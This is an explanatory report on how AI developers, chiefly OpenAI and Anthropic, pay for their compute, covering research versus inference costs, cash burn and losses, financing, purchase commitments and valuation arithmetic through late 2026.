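# How leading AI developers pay for very large compute budgets, and what this means for release timing and for competitors

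## What an AI developer's compute bill covers and how it can be paid

In Stanford eCorner's recorded talk *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said he did not care whether the company burned $500 million or $50 billion a year.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors build AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write, code and reason. The models run on specialised chips in data centres, both while learning and when answering users. This computing power is usually called "compute", a word also used for its cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that own data centres and lease out capacity by the hour or under long contracts. Spending has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all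 of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI* by the research group Epoch AI.

### Research compute and inference compute

Research compute is used to develop a model before any customer uses it. The training run that produces the finished model accounts for a small part of this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (model-generated material used to train other models) and models that were never released. The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips worked and what an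 hour of chip time cost.

Research compute is a fixed cost, meaning that it doesn't depend on sales. A training run costs the same whether a thousand people use the resulting model or a billion. Developers can still choose to do more research from one year to the next, and mostly they have.

Inference compute runs the finished model for its users, and it grows with use. A heavy user of ordinary software costs its maker little more than a light one, but ten times heavier use of AI costs the provider roughly ten times more, as an expert explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Providers therefore limit usage on flat monthly subscriptions and steer easy questions to smaller, cheaper models. Unexpectedly high demand can also reduce a provider's margins for a while. In 2025 demand for OpenAI's services exceeded the company's expectations,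 and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Its inference costs quadrupled, and its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, fell from 40% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

A developer can move chips between research and inference. If money runs short and customers are waiting, it can take capacity away from research and sell it as inference, which slows progress on the next model. It can also move capacity from inference to research, but only capacity that it controls. When a cloud provider runs the developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no control over those chips.

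### How large a share of costs

Compute was the largest expense at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies covered in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The two Chinese firms had just gone public and had to publish detailed accounts, so Epoch AI could take their compute costs directly from those. Anthropic was still private, so Epoch AI estimated its compute costs from figures in the news outlet The Information. Revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 and a loss of $5.2 billion imply total costs of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI used training costs of $4.1 billion as its figure for research compute. A gross margin of 40% implies that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, went on inference. That brings compute to $6.8 billion, or 70% of Anthropic's costs, compared with 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai.

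The Anthropic figure is the weakest of these. It is based on an "optimistic" company projection from December 2025, and it counts the whole direct cost of serving customers as compute, although that cost may include other expenses. The three companies' accounts also cover different lengths of time. By Epoch AI's own numbers, expenses were about six times revenue at MiniMax and more than eleven times at Z.ai, so its claim that they were two to three times revenue at all three companies fits only Anthropic.

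Epoch AI left OpenAI out because reports of its finances were too unclear, but better figures have since appeared for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was about 53% of its operating costs. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That was just under half of its total costs of $34 billion, which the technology writer Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. Compute therefore still looks like AI developers' largest expense, though it isn't more than half of every developer's costs in every year.

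### Four figures for one company

Altman spoke of burning money, and burning is different from spending. A developer that spends $50 billion on compute and takes in $50 billion from customers may burn very little. Four measures matter here:

- Cash burn is the cash a company pays out in a period beyond the cash it takes in, leaving aside money from investors and lenders.
- An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before financing items and tax. It includes costs that use no cash, such as shares that the company gives its staff as pay.
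- Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The cash leaves at once, but the cost enters the profit-and-loss account over several years, as the assets lose value.
- A purchase commitment is a contract to buy future compute, often payable whether or not the buyer uses it.

Anthropic published all the necessary numbers on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (EconoTimes and Tully, 2026) draws the following from it.

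| Measure | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cash burn | None: $3.45 billion more came in than went out |
| Operating loss | $693 million |
| Capital expenditure | $482 million |
| Purchase commitments | $630 billion in seven contracts for future compute |

All four are correct, but citing only one can make Anthropic look thrifty or reckless. Its capital expenditure is tiny because it rents data centres, and the companies it rents from record the cost of the buildings and chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

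The fifth figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion, is the most misleading. About $72 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which give investors a right to shares. Those rights became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as an expense even though no cash left the company.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 vary just as widely. According to The Decoder, the company burned about $8 billion in cash, while Zitron's documents show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $38.5 billion, or $60.4 billion before OpenAI assigned part of it to other holders. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an expected "net loss" of $9 billion for the year. That matches OpenAI's cash burn forecast from the same period, so the headline probably called cash burn a net loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have also counted revenue from cloud sales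 differently. When a cloud provider sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and pays for the compute. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of comparable sales through Microsoft and paid for none of the compute.

Purchase commitments turn inference compute from a cost that should rise and fall with use into a fixed one, because the developer has to reserve capacity years ahead. Tully found that 70% of Anthropic's contracts by value are non-cancellable, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Waiting to reserve capacity is also risky because supply is short. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) found that the industry lacked the compute to meet demand, even with the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure at nearly $700 billion for the year. A developer that reserves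 too little turns customers away or pays a premium, as OpenAI did in 2025, while one that reserves too much pays for idle machines.

### Where the money comes from

Sales are the least burdensome source of funds, since the developer owes customers only the service. The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

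A developer can also pay from cash that investors have already put in. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion; Tully counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. On either count, the company could cover a bad year without new funding. A developer without such reserves has to sell new shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, led by Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*.

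Borrowing is harder for a young company because lenders want to see years of steady income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic got around this. A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors to buy Google's AI chips, then leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, has promised to cover most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders with Broadcom's promise mostly accepted 5.75% interest, while the others, who are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5%. Google gives similar support to about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres that will house Anthropic's machines.

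In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from this case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. By late October, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing capacity, had fallen more than 30% in a month as investors compared infrastructure spending with revenue, so the next such loan may have worse terms.

Broadcom's promise is also an example of funding from suppliers, who gain when a developer buys more of their products. Sometimes suppliers invest directly. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, half of OpenAI's total costs that year. Such arrangements let a developer obtain compute before it can afford it. They also mean that a fall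 in demand for AI hurts both supplier and developer at once.

Finally, a wealthy parent company may pay for a developer's compute. Google DeepMind and the AI units of Meta and SpaceX receive compute from their parent companies, which can pay for it with profits from other businesses. Outsiders learn little about the true cost because, as Carpinelli and colleagues observe, Google and Meta do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units. Even wealthy parent companies have limited funds. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

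### Two invented developers

A hypothetical example helps show what sales do and do not achieve. Developers A and B do the same amount of research, but A has ten times the revenue. Both pay all their costs in cash in the year they incur them.

| Billions of dollars a year (invented) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 6 |
| Research compute | 30 | 30 |
| Inference compute | 20 | 2 |
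| Other costs | 15 | 10 |
| Still to find | 5 | 36 |

A spends more than B in total, $65 billion against $42 billion, but needs far less outside funding. Both have two thirds of their revenue left after paying for inference. That gives A $40 billion towards its $45 billion of research and other costs, while B has $4 billion towards $40 billion. If those costs and the share of revenue spent on inference stayed the same, A would break even at $67.5 billion in revenue, an eighth more than it has now, and B would break even at $60 billion, ten times its current revenue.

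A has a commercial lead, meaning more revenue or more customers than its rivals. In this example the lead is worth $31 billion a year, whatever A and B spend on research. If research cost each of them only $10 billion, A would have $15 billion left over and B would be $16 billion short. At $60 billion each, A would be $35 billion short and B $66 billion short, and both would depend on investors. The faster research budgets outgrow sales, the less a commercial lead protects a developer from having to raise money from investors.

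The table doesn't show which developer has a capability lead, meaning a stronger model than its rivals have, usually measured in months. B may well have the better model. That would not pay this year's bill, but customers may switch to B or accept higher prices. Investors may also cover the $36 billion because they expect the customers to come, much as lenders committed billions to Anthropic's data centres and chips before most of its revenue had arrived.

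The effect of model quality on sales is hard to measure. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributed this largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. But he also mentioned customers' trouble with Anthropic's data retention terms and a possible summer lull, and nobody has separated these effects.

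A commercial lead also doesn't last as long as the contracts a developer signs based on it. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was far above Anthropic's at the start of 2024, but Anthropic had nearly closed the gap by 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's lease on its Google chips runs for five years.

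## OpenAI: from half a billion dollars a year to 50 billion

Altman made his remark about burning money in the spring of 2024, at a Stanford seminar for aspiring entrepreneurs. The lecturer interviewing him, Ravi Belani, asked whether the cost of each new model would keep multiplying, and Altman said it probably would. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), Belani then said that OpenAI had burned $520 million in cash "last year", which would be 2023, and asked where the income would come from. Altman neither confirmed nor corrected Belani's figure.

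Altman began his reply by defending early release. ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best", he said, but OpenAI would keep releasing imperfect products because this gives people and institutions time to adapt and a chance to influence the technology. He acknowledged that the policy might one day stop making sense. He then said he didn't care if OpenAI burned even $50 billion a year, as long as it was on course to create far more value for society than it burned and found a way to pay the bills.

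Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, quoted only the second condition. A company can meet either condition without the other. If OpenAI's models help a drug company find a medicine, society gains, but most of the income may go to the drug company. Investors can also pay OpenAI's bills for years before anyone knows how much value it will create.

### Revenue, losses and burn

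OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion for research and development and nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times.

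In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company could break even if it wanted to (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). She was wrong in terms of operating loss, because even with no research and development OpenAI would have spent about $15 billion to earn $13 billion. Her claim is more plausible in cash terms, because the company burned only about $8 billion that year. A large cut to research might have closed that gap, but OpenAI would have risked falling behind other developers.

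OpenAI's cash burn was about $13 billion lower than its operating loss, largely because it paid staff partly in shares and covered some of its computing with credits from Microsoft. The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) described the $8 billion burn as what OpenAI "spent" in 2025, but its actual costs were more than four times that.

The best-known figure for 2026 comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who testified in May that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power that year, according to DPA's *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him and Altman. Brockman's figure is for spending, so it isn't comparable with Altman's $50 billion, which was for burn.

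OpenAI's cash burn has since come close to Altman's highest figure. The company is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The last column of the table comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in the summer of 2025.

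| Year | Revenue | Cash burn | Burn as a share of revenue | Share forecast in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $8 billion | 61% | – |
| 2026 (expected) | $35 billion | $45 billion | 129% | 57% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $40 billion | 38% | 57% |

Adding revenue and burn gives a rough estimate of how much cash OpenAI pays out, about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast therefore depends on sales growing much faster than costs. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI still paid out $145 billion, it would burn $75 billion. The actual burn would probably be somewhat lower, since fewer sales also mean less inference compute, but long contracts limit how much OpenAI could save.

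Tripling revenue in a year is ambitious but not absurd. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth of about 30% a quarter through the end of 2027 would reach the target. However, OpenAI won some of its recent growth with steep price cuts, which make it harder to cover costs. In October it also reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

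Reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The lower figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Excluding that pay, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, though its total loss still grew.

### Who covers the difference

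OpenAI has covered most of its cash burn by selling shares. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion round that valued the company at $300 billion. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). If investors pay the full amount and OpenAI's forecasts hold, the 2026 round alone will cover the $85 billion the company expects to burn in 2026 and 2027.

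The years after that look harder to fund. An OpenAI presentation from July 2026 projected total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. That is more than one and a half times the March funding round, which was three times the size of the previous one. The July total may be out of date, because 2026 has turned out much more expensive than planned.

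Investors have become more reluctant. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the Financial Times). By early December it had secured about $11 billion, equal to three months of cash burn at this year's rate, and had given investors more time to decide. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part.

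OpenAI also plans to borrow. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive, according to Dina. Long contracts reduce the amount it needs to borrow, because cloud providers pay to build the data centres and OpenAI pays them over the following years.

Some of OpenAI's investors, such as Amazon and Nvidia, are also its suppliers. Nvidia alone planned to put $30 billion into the March round. Money from such an investor can return to it as revenue. For example, Nvidia buys OpenAI shares, OpenAI uses the cash to rent data centres, and the data centres' owners buy chips from Nvidia. The rent still counts as cash burn, whereas compute that OpenAI pays for with Microsoft's credits does not.

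Unlike ordinary investments, these deals may partly be discounts on compute. Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on the supplier's chips. If other investors would have paid only $7 billion for the shares, the developer has in effect bought $10 billion of chips for shares worth $7 billion, a discount of 30%. The supplier can accept this if the chips cost it only $4 billion to make. It can also report the sale at full price. The developer's valuation then partly reflects how much the supplier wants the order.

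The objection is reasonable as a general warning, and Peterson likewise notes that investors who supply compute may profit from sales as well as from their shares. It is less convincing as an explanation of OpenAI's valuation in March. SoftBank, primarily an investment company, agreed to put in $30 billion at the same price. The later $11 billion came in at a valuation almost 50% higher, and the investors Faisal names for that round do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. Suppliers also have little reason to offer discounts while compute is scarce, unless they want to tie a large customer to their products for years. A smaller discount is still possible, but outsiders could measure it only if they knew the terms of both the share purchase and the compute contract.

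### The long-range compute target

OpenAI has given several totals for its future compute, and press reports often present them as one target that fell and then rose again.

| When | Total | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years, for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute spending through 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | About $750 billion | Compute spending through 2030, after new cloud contracts |
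| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The first two totals count different things over different periods. The $1.4 trillion was the value of deals that OpenAI had signed with cloud and chip companies, while the $600 billion was what it expected to spend by the end of the decade. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over five years is $120 billion. Measured by these annual averages, OpenAI cut its plans by a little under a third, compared with more than half if measured by the totals. Even the smaller figure probably overstates the cut, because spending was due to rise each year and a large part of the $1.4 trillion would have been spent after 2030 anyway.

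The increase from $600 billion to $750 billion is easier to interpret. Both figures are projections of compute spending through 2030, and the second includes new agreements with cloud providers, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). The $856 billion figure may include buildings or equipment that the other two leave out, and Stan warns that part of the increase could come from a change of definition. At $171 billion a year, the $856 billion figure is nearly back to the pace of the original commitments.

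OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, although planned spending on compute had grown. Stan attributes the drop to partners who finance much of the construction. Another possible reason is that between February and July OpenAI raised its forecast for 2030 revenue from more than $280 billion to $350 billion. If that is the main reason, the lower burn figure is only as reliable as a revenue forecast four years ahead.

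Altman defended the scale of the plans in November 2025, writing that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would do more harm. At that time the company planned to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity alone, according to Smith. Altman had earlier guessed, at Stanford, that somebody "more business-minded" at OpenAI was probably worrying about its spending. By mid-2026 the cloud budget was causing tension between him and Friar, according to OODA Loop.

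### What investors are paying for

Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers charge business customers by the token. Peterson asks whether selling access to models, by the token or by subscription, could ever justify the prices investors have paid.

Peterson starts with the price and works backwards. An investor who buys into OpenAI at $852 billion is paying for the cash the company will generate in the future. Cash that arrives later is worth less today. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year will pay 25 cents now for a dollar due in ten years, while one who wants 10% will pay 39 cents. Peterson assumes that OpenAI's revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years from $24 billion a year, and that its cash margin (the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment) rises steadily from minus 10%. After year ten, cash flow grows by 2% a year. Peterson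 then solves for the year-ten revenue that makes all this future cash worth $852 billion today.

| Return that investors want | Revenue needed if the cash margin reaches 25% | Revenue needed if it reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | $1,321 billion | $797 billion |
| 10% a year | $571 billion | $347 billion |

Investors who buy at this price are betting mainly on the cash OpenAI generates after 2036. In the most demanding case, it generates about $330 billion in year ten. If that amount then grows 2% a year and investors require a 15% return, the cash from all later years is worth $330 billion × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.6 trillion, at the end of year ten. Dividing by 1.15 ten times gives a value today of about $640 billion, three quarters of the price.

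At the current round's price of $1.25 trillion, with everything else unchanged, the required revenue under Peterson's formula rises to close to $2 trillion in the most demanding case and about $520 billion in the easiest. Starting from OpenAI's higher revenue today makes little difference, because doubling the starting figure lowers the requirement by only 2% to 3%.

OpenAI's forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 would exceed the lowest figure in the table six years early. The cash margin is the weaker part of the optimistic case. OpenAI would have to keep 40 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for research and new capacity, whereas in 2026 it is burning $1.29 for every dollar it takes in. Peterson's main case also assumes that OpenAI roughly breaks even over its first five years. If OpenAI instead burns the $278 billion shown in the July presentation, the revenue it needs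 in year ten rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of such sums. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Sales by the token would have to supply the rest, $295 billion in the easiest case and almost $1.3 trillion in the hardest.

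Token sales can grow quickly without bringing in much more money. On Vercel, a platform through which software companies buy access to models, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at list prices rose by only about 15%. This is weak evidence because it covers one month on one platform, but customers who can switch easily between models have good reason to pick the cheapest one that does the job.

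OpenAI has started looking for other sources of income. It introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August that business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. It also has a majority stake in a company that helps businesses install AI, and Friar has proposed licence fees and payments that depend on results in scientific work. These businesses would have to become enormous to meet much of OpenAI's need for cash. The consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI would need in the most demanding case.

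Scientific discoveries could bring in larger sums if OpenAI gets a share of the income from them. GPT-5 proposed experiments to the biotechnology company Ginkgo, whose automated laboratory carried them out and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work. Neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a royalty. Cheaper proteins would count towards Altman's first condition, value for society, but they would count towards the second only if OpenAI earns money from them.

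Peterson concludes that access sales alone could justify the valuations, but only under demanding assumptions, and that outsiders cannot tell which sources of income investors had in mind. The $852 billion valuation may be too high a target. It assumes that every share is worth as much as the newest ones, although new investors often receive protections that older shareholders lack. If the business is worth a quarter less, the revenue needed in the most demanding case drops to $982 billion.

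### The delayed listing

A stock market listing would let OpenAI raise money from far more investors than a private round can reach. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and at first expected to list within the year. By the end of that month it was considering a delay to 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman confirmed the delay in September and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", though not because of market conditions. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

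Waiting to list has not clearly helped OpenAI. Anthropic listed first, in November, at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion investors had expected, which has made OpenAI's price harder to defend. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should be more than 20% apart. Two investors said OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves soon, which would give buyers in the current round an immediate paper loss. The amount a listing raises matters more than the valuation for paying the compute bill. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, and the same sum would cover OpenAI's cash burn for a little over two years at the 2026 rate.

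## Anthropic: fast-growing sales and 895 billion dollars of commitments

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and, unlike OpenAI, now covers its compute bill from sales. Its prospectus of 26 October 2026 gave results only up to June. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and filled in the total for future commitments, which the first version had left blank, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The third-quarter figures are not yet audited.

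### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2026, it took in more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it bought at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

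Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Adjusted operating profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its operating results. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. About $3.9 billion of the $6.6 billion came in the first half, so the third quarter contributed roughly $2.7 billion before capital expenditure, even though Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

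### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104 billion over nine months. As in the first half, most of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

Such a loss would arise if, for example, an investor lent a company $10 billion with the option to swap the loan for 100 million shares, worth $100 each at the time, and the share price then doubled. The investor could now claim shares worth $20 billion, so the company would have to record a debt of $20 billion and book the extra $10 billion as an expense, without paying out any money. The debt would disappear once the investor took the shares.

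Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, which made its notes much more valuable. Revaluing them accounts for $94.3 billion, or about 91%, of the nine-month net loss. The operating loss accounts for another $1.3 billion, and other items outside normal operations account for the remaining $8.5 billion or so. The revaluation reflects a real loss to older shareholders, because the noteholders get a larger part of the company than their money would buy today, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay for its compute.

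### The compute bill

Anthropic reports its revenue as a multiple of its compute and infrastructure expense. The multiple was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third. Dividing revenue by these numbers gives the compute bill:

- Second quarter: $11.555 billion ÷ 2.08 = about $5.6 billion.
- Third quarter: $16.956 billion ÷ 1.72 = about $9.9 billion.

These results fit the totals in the prospectus. EconoTimes put compute expense for the first half at $8.945 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, when revenue was also much lower. The nine-month total is $18.808 billion, which leaves $9.863 billion for the third quarter.

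| 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

The third quarter was worse than the second but better than the first. A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's compute spending exceeded its revenue. It spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

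At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 is a calendar-year forecast, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its compute expense for 2026 will be about $29 billion.

It is unclear how much of this goes to research and how much to serving customers. Kahn gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers in the first half and $9.7 billion as compute and infrastructure for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, far more than the $8.945 billion that Anthropic reports for all its compute. The research figure may include salaries and other costs. The multiple can't show how profitable it is to serve a customer, because it covers research too.

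### Compute at short notice

Compute under short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill, just over half. Anthropic writes that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It does not name the supplier, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has identified Anthropic as the SpaceX customer that paid almost exactly $5.0 billion in the quarter.

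Anthropic doesn't disclose how much extra it pays for short-term compute, but a rough estimate is possible. To keep revenue at 2.08 times compute spending, the compute bill would have had to be $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it was. If the whole difference was a premium on short-term compute, Anthropic could have had the same machines for about a third less under long contracts. The true premium may be higher, because Anthropic also says its use of compute became more efficient, which should have raised the multiple. It may also be lower, because some of the new machines may have gone to research, which brings in no revenue at first, and because price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The price cuts explain only a small part of the fall in the multiple, which would have been 1.78 without them.

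Anthropic plans to replace this expensive compute through a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. It reserves the buildings early and orders the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. The five-year leases signed so far come to $125.2 billion before interest, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

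Short-term compute has the advantage that Anthropic can stop paying for it fairly soon, and part of the premium is for that flexibility.

### Commitments until 2045

The November amendment put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. October's press reports gave anything from $542 billion to $800 billion, because reporters had to add up the contracts themselves and included different ones. A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total slightly to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are very uneven:

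| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The late 2020s are therefore the hardest period. To earn $1.72 for every dollar of compute in those years, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue. At the end of October 2026, its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

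Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments belongs to contracts that can still be terminated, or that depend on a condition such as the supplier finding finance. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Only $4.3 billion of this $213.8 billion falls in the first twelve months, so the flexibility helps little in the near term.

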